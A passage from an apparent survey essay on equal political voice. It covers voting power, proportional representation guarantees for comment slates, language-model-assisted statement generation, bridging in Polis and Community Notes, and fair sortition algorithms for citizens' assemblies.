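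Ingham and Kolodny reply that partial credit doesn't make the white voter more powerful. A voter's power depends on what would happen if that voter alone voted differently. A white voter who votes for white supremacy gets some credit for the result, but so would a Black voter who voted for it, and neither would get any for voting against it. The white voter has more power only if we assume that whatever changed this voter's mind would also have changed other white voters' minds. They compare this to a man who prays for rain only when it is forecast. One could say that if he had prayed on a dry day, rain would have been forecast, but that doesn't give him power over the weather.

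They also construct a case where a minority member has more power than someone in the majority. Voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5, while voters 2 and 3 vote together. If they side with voter 1 a quarter of the time, Abizadeh's measure gives these scores on a proposal that voter 1 supports:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being on the winning side | 25% | 75% |
| Score for voting yes | 0.25 | 0.19 |
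| Score for voting no | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Voter 1 scores higher either way, mainly because voter 1 is more often decisive. But this comparison gives voter 1 credit for being able to help defeat a proposal that voter 1 wants to pass. If both vote for what they want, voter 5 scores 0.56 and voter 1 scores 0.25.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, defends a broader idea of power that doesn't require a person to do anything. Suppose a small business owner can't move, but the government keeps taxes low for fear that similar firms will leave. If all these firms came to prefer higher taxes and better schools, the government would provide those instead. Abizadeh says the owner has power, not just luck, because policy changes with the owner's preferences. Someone who merely benefits from an old water system has no such power, because the pipes would carry water whatever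 that person wanted.

This explains why belonging to a majority is valuable, but it makes power much more like the prospect of getting one's way. The bypass example showed that a single vote can't give two groups with opposed views an equal prospect of getting their way unless it stops responding to what people want. Ingham and Kolodny add that if equality depended on how people vote, citizens could upset it just by starting to think for themselves. They suggest that the minority's complaint may instead be about preferences that always go unsatisfied, oppressive laws, or the power of white voters as a group. A person can therefore have an equal say and still have a serious complaint about always losing.

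Some remedies keep the rules equal for everyone. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) study a system that gives each voter a stock of votes to spread over several decisions. If 700 people each cast one vote on every issue, 300 opponents can win one issue 900 to 700 by casting three votes each and skipping two others. The majority can save votes too, so the minority wins only when it cares a lot about an issue and the majority doesn't. In *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, Stojanović (2026) argues that frequent referendums can solve the problem, because people have many identities and nobody is in the minority on every issue. Referendums don't help where the same division decides every vote, as in Ingham and Kolodny's country.

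Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking AI systems for groups whose preferences they disregard over long periods. By one standard, a group with 30% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 30% of the decisions. Justified representation is a related guarantee for systems that choose several statements at once.

### Comments instead of votes

Anyone who knows a committee's voting weights and threshold can calculate each member's power before the vote. None of the billions of numerical weights in a language model that summarises comments is the weight of a participant. A comment's effect may depend on its wording, its length, its position in the file and what everyone else wrote. The same comments can also produce different summaries on different runs.

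"Decisive" has no obvious meaning here. Removing one comment might change a few words of the summary without changing anything a council would act on. An analyst has to decide which changes matter, such as a particular reason appearing or disappearing. There is also no short list of possible inputs to count, since people can write anything.

Anonymity also becomes ambiguous when people submit comments instead of ballots. A ballot contains only a person's choice, while a comment also reflects how well that person writes. Software that removes names would produce the same summary if two residents swapped comments. Now suppose one resident wrote 600 polished words for closing the main street and another wrote a dozen misspelt words against it. If they swapped opinions but kept their own writing styles, the summary might lean the other way. Equal influence requires that this swap make no difference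 either, which removing names can't guarantee.

If software handles a long consultation by dividing the comments into batches, summarising each batch and then summarising the summaries, it works rather like the election with three districts. A view that many people share could disappear from the final summary because of how its supporters' comments were divided among the batches.

Nobody can determine a participant's influence by inspecting the model, so Bachmann and colleagues propose looking only at inputs and outputs and counting how often a system violates conditions such as participation. Researchers can also estimate influence by changing one person's comment and seeing how the summary changes.

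## Representing groups defined by opinion: proportional slates and cross-group agreement

When a language model summarises comments, each participant's influence is hard to measure. A council could avoid this problem by asking residents to vote on one another's comments and then publishing the few that best represent the town. Anyone with access to the votes could recalculate the result. The council would still need a rule for selecting the comments, and simply choosing the most popular ones can leave a large minority unrepresented.

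### Justified representation

Suppose 1,000 residents each approve any statements they agree with, and a council can publish five. Of these residents, 600 approve all of statements a1 to a5, 250 approve only statement b, and 150 approve only statement c. If the council published the five most popular statements, it would publish a1 to a5, and 400 residents would see no statement they support.

Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for such lists in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). If n people share k places, there is one place for every n/k people. A group of that size whose members all approve some statement therefore shouldn't go completely unrepresented. Let A_i be the set of statements that person i approves, and let W be the slate, meaning the k statements on the list. W provides justified representation (JR) unless there is a group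 of people G such that:

- G has at least n/k members;
- at least one statement is in A_i for every member i of G; and
- no member of G approves anything in W.

In the example, n/k is 200. The 250 supporters of b have a claim, so the slate a1 to a5 fails the test. It passes if b replaces a5. The 150 supporters of c have no claim because there are fewer than 200 of them.

JR satisfies anonymity, since it depends only on how many people hold each combination of views. But when the council chooses the length of the list, it also decides how large a group must be to have a claim to representation. With seven places instead of five, the threshold falls from 200 people to 143, and the supporters of c gain a claim. On a list of any reasonable length, JR doesn't guarantee a place for a point that only one resident makes, such as the loss of a step-free route to a clinic. A council that also wants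 to catch unusual reasons has to look for them separately.

### What a demographic check would find

Suppose the town has two ethnic groups of 500 people each. Half of b's supporters belong to each group, while all of c's supporters belong to group B. An auditor could compare the share of each group that approves at least one statement on the slate:

| Slate | Group A | Group B | Satisfies JR? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
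| a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | 75% | 45% | No |
| a1, a2, a3, a4, c | 75% | 75% | No |
| a1, a2, a3, a4, b | 100% | 70% | Yes |
| a1, a2, a3, b, c | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The auditor would object to the most popular slate, but only because of the people who support c. Replacing a5 with c makes the two ethnic groups' shares equal but still leaves 250 people without a statement they support. Replacing a5 with b instead satisfies JR but leaves a gap of 30 percentage points between the ethnic groups. Here the council can pass both tests by publishing three of the majority's statements along with b and c.

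Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, argue that JR has practical advantages over demographic checks for ranking online comments. A platform doesn't need to know or guess anyone's race or religion. The relevant groups also change with the subject, since the same people can divide differently over New York's budget than over a basketball game. And because a group has a claim only if its members agree on something, an auditor doesn't have to test the many combinations of age, sex, education and religion whose members may have nothing in common. These advantages don't remove the demographic complaint, because if the 150 people in group B always fell just short of the threshold, they could fairly object that a test based on opinion never helped them.

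### Why the basic guarantee is too weak

A slate containing a1, b and three statements that nobody approves also satisfies JR. The 600 people who support a1 to a5 make up 60% of the town, but JR entitles them to only one place.

Extended justified representation (EJR) gives larger groups a larger claim on the slate. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) states the condition for every whole number ℓ from 1 to k. If at least ℓ × n/k people all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of them must approve ℓ statements on the slate. In the example, 600 people are three times the threshold and agree on five statements, so the slate must include at least three of those. It must also include b, and any statement can fill the fifth place.

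Proportional approval voting is one rule that satisfies EJR. Each person adds 1 point to a slate's score for the first statement on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the slate with the most points wins. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, contrasts this scoring with coverage, which counts only how many people approve at least one statement.

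| Slate | Proportional score | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five a statements | 1,370 | 600 |
| Four a statements and b | 1,500 | 850 |
| Three a statements, b and c | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| One a statement, b, c and two that nobody approves | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the proportional score, a fourth *a* statement and *c* tie for the last place. The *a* statement would add a quarter of a point for each of 600 people, and *c* would add a full point for each of 150, so either would add 150 points. Coverage favours *c*, but it gives the same score to a slate with three majority statements as to one that wastes two places.

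*Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) notes that a slate satisfying EJR always exists and that a computer can find one in a reasonable time. But EJR assumes that people are better off with each additional statement they approve. That assumption makes sense for committee members or park benches, but less so when each statement is a complete position on an issue, because a person may only need one that describes their view well.

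*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a slate of two statements for two people. Each person rates one specific statement at 3 and the other person's at 0. Both people rate two vaguer statements at 2. The two specific statements fail EJR, adapted to ratings, because the vague ones give each person a total of 4 instead of 3. Fish and colleagues prefer the specific ones because they show what each person thinks.

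Their alternative is balanced justified representation (BJR). It assigns each person to one statement on the slate, with n/k people, rounded up or down, per statement. The slate satisfies BJR if some assignment leaves no group of at least n/k people who would all rate the same other statement at or above some level and their assigned statements below that level. In the 1,000-person example, this rules out the slate with a1, b and three useless statements. Only 200 of the majority can be assigned to a1. The other 400 are left with statements they don't approve, though they all approve a2.

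Under BJR, a group has grounds for complaint only if another statement would raise every member's rating from below some common level to that level or higher. It isn't enough that each member would prefer the other statement. Fish and colleagues show that without this restriction, in some cases every possible slate would give some group grounds for complaint.

### Letting a language model write the statements

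All these guarantees depend on which statements are available. If 200 residents want slower traffic but each writes a comment that includes a personal grievance nobody else shares, they may have no statement in common and so no claim to representation. A language model could write a statement they would all approve.

Fish and colleagues' generative social choice uses a model for two tasks: predicting how a given participant would rate a given statement, and writing a statement for a group. To produce k statements, the software repeats three steps:

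1. It looks for a statement that n/k of the remaining participants would all rate highly. More exactly, it maximises the lowest rating among the n/k people who like the statement most.
2. It adds the statement to the slate.
3. It assigns those n/k people to the statement and removes them from later rounds.

If the model performed both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy BJR for every statement that anyone could write. To see why, suppose n/k people would all rate some missing statement at 5 or higher, but rate their assigned statements below 5. At the start of the round in which the software first removed one of them, the whole group was still present and the missing statement was available. The statement chosen in that round must therefore have been rated at 5 or higher by at least n/k people. The person removed then rates their assigned statement at 5 or higher, which contradicts the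 assumption.

Real models make mistakes. In August 2024 the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion, using a sample matched to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants wrote about their opinions and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's predictions of withheld ratings were off by 0.93 points on average and put 86.7% of pairs of different ratings in the right order. The model was worse at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering software to find the groups and GPT-4o to write statements for them.

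A new sample of 100 people then rated the resulting five statements and five that GPT-4o had written in response to a single prompt containing everyone's answers. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

| | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Described "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
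| Described less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

A group would have needed 20 members to violate BJR. Neither slate came close, although the researchers could test each slate only against the other's five statements. The single prompt did nearly as well, so the experiment is weak evidence that the more elaborate procedure matters in practice. The main advantage of that procedure is that a designer can state what it should guarantee and then test for failures. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the final slate and on one another's statements, and rejecting the slate if those votes reveal a violation. This protects participants even if the model predicted their preferences incorrectly.

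In a sequel that keeps the main title *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) divide up words instead of places on the slate. Suppose nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. A report that gives each opinion one short statement makes them look equally common. Under the word-based version of BJR, the majority's opinion would get 90% of the available words.

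Boehmer and colleagues also showed that if the model only finds statements with half as many supporters as the best possible one, and makes no other mistakes, a group must be twice as large to have the same guarantee. This matters for equal voice because a model might be worse at finding common ground among people who write unusually or hold unpopular views. A single average accuracy figure wouldn't show whose guarantee was weaker.

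They tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates were about 160 words long, or two words per reviewer and four per Bowling Green participant. PROSE had a higher average rating than all four alternatives on every dataset, although two of the 16 differences weren't statistically significant. Between 5% and 19% of the other statements the researchers tried revealed a violation, compared with 13% to 68% for the alternatives. But GPT-4o supplied all the ratings, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have agreed.

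Grossi objects more generally to using language models here because citizens can't realistically retrace the calculations that led a model with a vast number of parameters to write one statement rather than another. He recommends simpler algorithms for high-stakes decisions, even if they perform somewhat worse. Selecting statements that participants wrote themselves meets this objection, but it misses any common ground that nobody put into words.

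### Representation as a constraint on ranking

News sites and social media platforms usually rank comments by a score such as popularity or civility. Revel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, kept the score but made representation a design constraint by requiring the top k comments to satisfy justified representation (JR).

They used data from Remesh, a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on other people's answers. A representative sample of Americans had discussed campus protests there in the summer of 2024. For each of ten questions, with between 105 and 310 participants, the researchers selected eight comments using three scores:

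- Engagement is the number of participants who approve a comment.
- Diverse approval is the comment's approval rate among left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning participants, whichever is lowest.
- The Perspective score comes from Google software that rates a comment's text for seven qualities, including respect, reasoning and curiosity.

To impose JR, their algorithm repeatedly picks the comment that the most unrepresented people approve, as long as at least n/k of them approve it. It then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

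| Score | Questions satisfying JR without the constraint | Unrepresented without it | Unrepresented with it | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

Unrepresented people are those who approve none of the eight comments. The score ratio is the total score of the unconstrained list divided by that of the constrained one, so 1.05 means that the unconstrained list scored 5% higher. The paper's text reports a ratio of 1.18 for Perspective, but its results for the ten questions average 1.12. Even 1.12 overstates the loss that JR requires, because the highest-scoring Perspective comments already satisfied JR on every question. A platform could have kept them with no loss in score. The loss came from an algorithm that always starts with the comments covering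 the most people.

In theory, the best eight-comment slate by diverse approval can score up to eight times as much as the best one that satisfies JR. But if participants fall into γ groups, where γ is less than the number of places k, and the members of each group all approve at least one comment in common, the ratio can't exceed k/(k − γ). For two groups and eight places, this is 8/6, or about 1.33. In the Remesh data, requiring JR lowered scores only a little because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy it, which left the other six or seven places unconstrained.

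Each participant had voted on only a small share of the comments. Remesh used a model to predict the missing votes, and the researchers counted a predicted probability of at least about 50% as approval. The figures therefore count some people as satisfied based on predicted votes. No users saw the new rankings, so the experiment can't show how these would affect a live discussion.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared more methods on six of the Remesh questions. The researchers classed a question as controversial if five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of participants unrepresented, and as consensual if they left fewer than 5%. Only two questions, with 105 and 307 participants, were controversial. The researchers tested engagement, bridging (their name for diverse approval), a method that spreads its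 choices across the range of opinions, approximate versions of JR and BJR, and their own DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for dissimilar opinions to BJR.

No method was best at everything. On the controversial questions, DiverseBJR usually left the fewest people unrepresented with only two or three places. With a moderate number of places, the method that spreads its choices sometimes did better than JR and BJR. Choosing the most popular opinions represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Bridging did better than choosing by popularity but usually worse than the JR-based methods.

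The advantages of JR-based methods appeared again in 174 groups of five from a British experiment in which everyone had voted on every opinion in their group. This suggests that the advantages didn't come from Remesh's predicted votes, although choosing among five opinions is a much easier task. The findings about redundancy are harder to interpret because the paper's definition of near-duplicates can include two opinions even if 80% of participants voted differently on them.

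### Bridging and Polis

Justified representation (JR) guarantees large groups with shared opinions some representation on a slate, while bridging favors statements supported by people who usually disagree. Facebook has used bridging to rank comments, X uses it to choose fact-checking notes, and Polis, the platform used in Finland's national consultation, uses it to find common ground.

Polis first has to work out who usually disagrees. Grossi describes three steps:

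1. Participants vote on only some statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. Each participant is now a point in a space with one dimension per statement. A standard technique, principal component analysis, flattens this space to two dimensions while keeping the points as close as possible to their original positions.
3. The software sorts participants into clusters so that the total squared distance between people and the centre of their cluster is as small as possible.

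Grossi questions each step on democratic grounds. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no votes, and the clustering can put someone in a group whose centre is far from their views.

Polis then calculates what it calls group-informed consensus. Revel and colleagues describe the score as the product of the approval rates across groups:

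score(s) = p_1(s) × p_2(s) × … × p_g(s)

Here p_1(s) is the share of cluster 1 that agrees with statement s, and g is the number of clusters. Suppose there are two clusters, with 900 and 100 people.

| | Cluster of 900 | Cluster of 100 | Total agreeing | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement X | 810 (90%) | 0 (0%) | 810 | 0 |
| Statement Y | 540 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 600 | 0.36 |

X has 210 more supporters, but Y wins because both clusters tend to agree with it.

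Suppose one more person agrees with Y. If that person is in the small cluster, that cluster's agreement rate rises to 61% and the score rises by 0.006, to 0.366. If the person is in the large cluster, the score rises by about 0.00067, one-ninth as much.

The ratio also depends on how popular the statement is in each cluster. A switched vote changes the score by the other cluster's approval rate divided by the size of the voter's own cluster. If 80% of the large cluster and 20% of the small one agree with the statement, a vote in the small cluster has 36 times the effect of a vote in the large one.

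Diverse approval can be even more unequal because only the lowest rate counts. If 80% of the large cluster and 60% of the small one agree with a statement, 180 people in the large cluster could change their minds without affecting the statement's score.

### Community Notes

On X, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The company's researchers published the basic method in 2022, when the program was called Birdwatch. Unlike Polis, it doesn't sort people into clusters. It places them along a scale:

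1. The software turns each rating into a number, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful.
2. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as μ + b_u + b_n + f_u × f_n. The average rating is μ, and b_u is higher for users who rate generously. The values f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the software infers from the ratings. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The last term, b_n, is the helpfulness that shared viewpoint doesn't explain.
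3. The software adjusts all these values until the predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It also penalises large values, and does so more heavily for b_n than for the positions, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can.
4. A note earns the status "helpful" if its b_n is above a cut-off.

In a simplified case, 900 raters are at +1 on the scale and 100 are at −1. The average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and there are no penalties. A partisan note that 90% of the large side and 10% of the small side find helpful gets 820 positive ratings, which the model fits exactly with b_n = 0 and f_n = 0.4. A note that 60% of each side finds helpful gets only 600 positive ratings but ranks higher because its b_n is 0.1.

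In this case, b_n is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5. Each side has equal weight in that average, whatever its size, so a rater on the smaller side again has nine times the effect of one on the larger side. The penalties and the inferred positions would change the exact ratio in the real system.

### Is unequal weight a fair price for common ground?

The best argument for bridging is that it keeps minorities from being outvoted every time. If the cluster of 900 filled every list with its favourite statements, the other 100 people would have little reason to take part. Multiplying approval rates means that the majority's statements need some support from outside the majority. Revel and colleagues also cite research finding that comments with diverse approval tend to be less toxic and more informative than comments that are merely popular.

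A defender could add that Polis doesn't favour anyone by name. If two participants swapped all their votes, they would normally swap clusters too, and the scores would stay the same, so Polis can satisfy anonymity. Diverse approval as Revel and colleagues calculated it doesn't, because they grouped participants by their stated politics. If a conservative and a liberal swapped votes but kept their labels, the scores could change.

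Anonymity isn't enough for equal voice, though. A participant in the large cluster has much less effect on the scores than one in the small cluster, because more people agree with them. The difference might be justified if the minority had more at stake, but the software forms clusters from patterns of agreement, which don't show how much a decision would affect anyone.

The weights also depend on technical choices, such as the number of clusters. Suppose the software split the cluster of 900 into two clusters of 450, and 60% of each still agreed with statement Y. A vote in the small cluster would then count 4.5 times as much as a vote in either of the others, instead of nine times, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A small cluster could also block any statement if its members all agreed not to support it, since a statement with no support in one cluster scores zero.

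Bridging doesn't reliably represent minorities either. Revel and colleagues give an example with 12 people in two camps of six and three comments to select. Each camp has its own comment, which at least four of its members approve. Three other comments are supported only by the same two people, one from each camp. Diverse approval selects those three because they are the only ones with any support on both sides. Ten of the 12 people approve none of the selected comments, though both camps are large enough to have a claim under JR.

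JR protects minorities in a way that fits equal influence better. With ten places and 1,000 people, any group of 100 that agrees on a statement is entitled to representation, but it has no veto over what the other 900 put in their places. A council that also wants common ground can satisfy JR first and use bridging to fill any remaining places. In the Remesh experiment, this approach reduced the share of unrepresented people from 15% to 4%, and the list chosen without the JR requirement scored only 6% higher on diverse approval.

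The council should still publish how many people agreed with each statement. Statement Y is a good place to start a conversation between the two clusters, but more people agreed with X, and a reader who saw only the bridging scores wouldn't know that.

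## Choosing participants: demographic quotas and equal chances of selection

A council hears only from people who chose to respond, however carefully it selects statements. Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to avoid this problem by choosing participants through a lottery. This practice, called sortition, usually combines random selection with demographic quotas.

Organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen residents. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers of a national assembly have to choose towns before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses this problem. Typically only 2% to 5% of those invited accept. These volunteers state their age, gender, education and other relevant traits. The organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and software draws a panel that meets every quota.

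### Equal chances for whom?

Suppose a town of 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates invites everyone to join a panel of 20. Graduates volunteer three times as often.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Volunteers | 150 | 50 |
| **Simple lottery among volunteers** | | |
| Places, on average | 15 | 5 |
| Each volunteer's chance | 10% | 10% |
| Average resident's chance | 1.5% | 0.5% |
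| **Lottery with a quota of ten each** | | |
| Places | 10 | 10 |
| Each volunteer's chance | 6.7% | 20% |
| Average resident's chance | 1% | 1% |

The simple lottery gives every volunteer the same chance of selection, but because graduates volunteer three times as often, the average graduate is three times as likely to be selected as the average non-graduate. Under the quota, the average graduate and the average non-graduate have the same chance, but a graduate who volunteers is only a third as likely to be selected as a non-graduate who volunteers.

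One reason to compare only the volunteers' chances is that only they want a place. The other 1,800 residents turned one down, like Brighouse's uninterested Sandy. But the panel is supposed to represent the whole town, which is a reason to compare all residents' chances. If non-graduates decline because they work at weekends or doubt that anyone wants their opinion, a simple lottery among the volunteers reproduces that disadvantage on the panel.

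The second argument is stronger when a panel will advise on behalf of everyone. But the 1% is only an average. A resident who would never accept an invitation has no chance of selection, with or without a quota, so the quota equalises average chances between groups, not between individuals. Equal chances still matter among the volunteers in each group, because the quota gives no reason to prefer one graduate to another.

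If everyone invited had to serve, a simple lottery would give every resident exactly a 1% chance of selection. But as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out, the lottery could still leave out a whole group by bad luck. A minority making up 10% of the town would have no members on about one panel in eight.

### Raising the lowest chance

Real assemblies use four to eight kinds of quota at once, which makes it hard to find a panel that meets them all. Older software chose people one at a time, avoiding anyone whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

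Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, introduced an algorithm called LEXIMIN that calculates those chances before drawing anyone:

1. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and works out how likely each should be, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible.
2. It looks for another valid panel that would improve the result, for instance by including people whose chances are still low, and adds it to the list.
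3. It repeats these steps until no other panel would help. If several solutions have the same lowest chance, it prefers the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on.
4. It draws one panel from the list using the calculated probabilities.

There are far too many possible panels to list, but a small selection of them is always enough to achieve the best set of chances. The quotas are a design constraint here, and the software's goal is to make the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

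Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the Sortition Foundation's previous algorithm, on data from ten real panels. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. In that pool, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. On the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

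LEGACY was unfair whether one compares volunteers or residents. It gave the lowest chances to volunteers with several overrepresented traits. Among residents, frequent volunteering by such people could offset their low chance of being chosen. But the unluckiest volunteer's chance was typically less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, such people would have to accept invitations more than 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible when 2% to 5% of invited citizens accept on average.

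### Manipulation, mixing and public draws

Raising the lowest chance can push other chances very high. Suppose the town also wants ten people under 45 and ten aged 45 or over, and has 500 residents in each combination of age and education. If younger graduates fill x of the 20 places, older non-graduates must also fill x, and the other two combinations must fill 10 − x each. The quotas allow any x from 0 to 10, so the division of places depends on the selection rule. The table compares LEXIMIN with three alternatives, assuming each rule gives volunteers with the same traits the same chance.

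| Rule | 120 older graduates | 30 younger graduates | 40 older non-graduates | 10 younger non-graduates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEXIMIN: raise the lowest chance | 6.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 75% |
| Minimax: reduce the highest chance | 2.1% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Goldilocks: balance the two | 2.9% | 22% | 16% | 35% |
| MaxEntropy: make all valid panels equally likely | 3.9% | 18% | 13% | 46% |

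Under LEXIMIN, a younger graduate who pretended not to have a degree would raise their chance of selection from 8.3% to 68%. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, report that people can sometimes guarantee themselves a place this way. Organisers told them that people who lie usually claim to belong to a more marginalised group, and choose traits that are hard to check. Minimax reduces the incentive to lie but often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

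Baharav and Flanigan's own rule, Goldilocks, minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

The same lie would then raise the graduate's chance from 22% to 33%. On seven of nine real panels, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. On four of the nine, however, the quotas made at least one person certain to be selected under any rule, so every rule matched the best possible highest chance. On the hardest panel, Goldilocks's highest chance was 1.38 times the best possible figure, while LEXIMIN's was 3.5 times.

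*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Its rule, MaxEntropy, is easy to explain. To fill a panel of 20, organizers could draw 20 names at random and start again whenever the draw breaks a quota. The paper's software gets the same result much faster, and produced a panel for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

MaxEntropy tends to mix traits better than LEXIMIN. In the example, it gives each combination of age and education about five places, so the average resident in each has close to a 1% chance. LEXIMIN meets every quota but gives older graduates and younger non-graduates a 1.5% chance and the other two combinations 0.5%. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) had already warned that the right numbers of women and of young people don't guarantee the right number of young women.

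However, MaxEntropy gives some volunteers very little chance of selection. Across 47 real lotteries, the lowest chance given to any volunteer had a median of 0.8% under MaxEntropy and 5.2% under LEXIMIN. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version that aims for LEXIMIN's individual chances but otherwise makes the draw as random as possible. Its panels contained about 10% more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's, so organisers can get much of the mixing while keeping the higher minimum chance. However, this version takes longer to run, and finished on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

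Volunteers also need to be able to check that the draw was honest. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could see how many of the panels they were on. Baharav and Flanigan found that converting Goldilocks's output into such a list hardly changed the highest and lowest chances of selection. MaxEntropy spreads its probability over far more panels. With 1,000 volunteers, de Azevedo and Gölz can guarantee only that a list of 10,000 panels will probably keep every volunteer's chance within 2.5 percentage points of the intended figure, a large margin when many chances are only a few per cent. Volunteers can't tell from a public draw whether the organisers chose the right quotas.

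### Why represent groups at all?

Quotas can be defended as a way to equalise residents' chances. They also serve descriptive representation, the idea that decision-makers should include people who share a group's experiences. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that this is most valuable in four situations: when a group distrusts those who have dominated it, when its interests are not yet fully articulated, when society has questioned its ability to rule, and when past discrimination has made government seem less legitimate to its members. In the first two situations, decision-makers from the group improve the discussion itself, because they can communicate with other members and recognise problems that outsiders miss.

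Critics ask why organisers should set quotas for women or non-graduates but not for left-handed people. Mansbridge replies that left-handers should be represented when the decision affects them differently, as in the design of surgical instruments. By this test, an assembly on closing a main street to cars might need a quota for disabled residents more than one based on education.

Mansbridge thinks disadvantaged groups usually need to be represented in a discussion in proportion to their share of the population, not by a single member each. A lone member may not voice an unpopular view, and others may dismiss it as one person's opinion. Several members can also join different subgroups of the discussion and show where they disagree with each other.

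A more serious objection is that quotas treat people as samples of a trait. Choosing a woman to represent women may suggest that all women share an essential nature. Mansbridge considers this the greatest drawback of reserving places for groups, and quotes the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote that similarity to constituents "says nothing about what the representative does". New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other state in the 1970s, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. Young still supported group representation, and accepted that people can share a perspective while holding different opinions.

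The political theorist Anne Phillips defends quotas without assuming that members of a group share a nature. Phillips writes that if a group has far fewer representatives than chance would produce, this suggests that "certain voices are being silenced or suppressed". Mansbridge similarly treats reserved places as a way to offset whatever is keeping a group out, to be dropped once that barrier is gone. This reasoning suits citizens' assemblies well, because a quota of ten non-graduates corrects for their lower response rate without asking any of them to speak for non-graduates in general.

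Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers measure. *Equal Participation in the Post-Democratic Age* (2017) warns that advantaged citizens may dominate a lottery among volunteers. The ten non-graduates come from the 5% who said yes, and may be more confident or have more free time than the other 95%. Such differences can also reduce public support for an assembly. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* found that involving an assembly made a decision process seem more legitimate, but that even small biases in its membership substantially reduced this gain.

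### Equality before and after the draw

Suppose the town lets the panel of 20 make a binding decision by majority vote. Before the draw, the average resident has a 1% chance of holding one-twentieth of the votes. That gives an expected share of 1/2,000, the same as if everyone voted. After the draw, 20 people have all the votes and the other 1,980 have none.

Some philosophers think an equal chance can be enough for political equality. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defines it as an "equal (chance of) influence" and describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one ballot drawn at random decides the result. Each voter is equally likely to be decisive. If 30% of people vote for an option, it has a 30% chance of winning, so a minority that would lose every majority vote wins some of the time.

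Lottery voting differs from an assembly because everyone votes before the draw, so the result can depend on any voter's choice, whereas residents who aren't drawn for an assembly don't express a choice at all. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders 2008) offers an account of fairness that fits assemblies better. When people have equal claims to something that not all of them can have, a lottery is fair because it gives each of them an equal chance of getting it. This justifies drawing lots for 20 seats in a discussion, but not for the right to vote on the plan, because votes aren't scarce, as with the earlier lottery for the franchise.

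Taking turns might be a good defence in a small town with frequent assemblies, but in a large country few people would ever get a turn. If a country of 50 million adults drew a new panel of 100 every week for 60 years, it would fill 312,000 places, enough for about 0.6% of its citizens.

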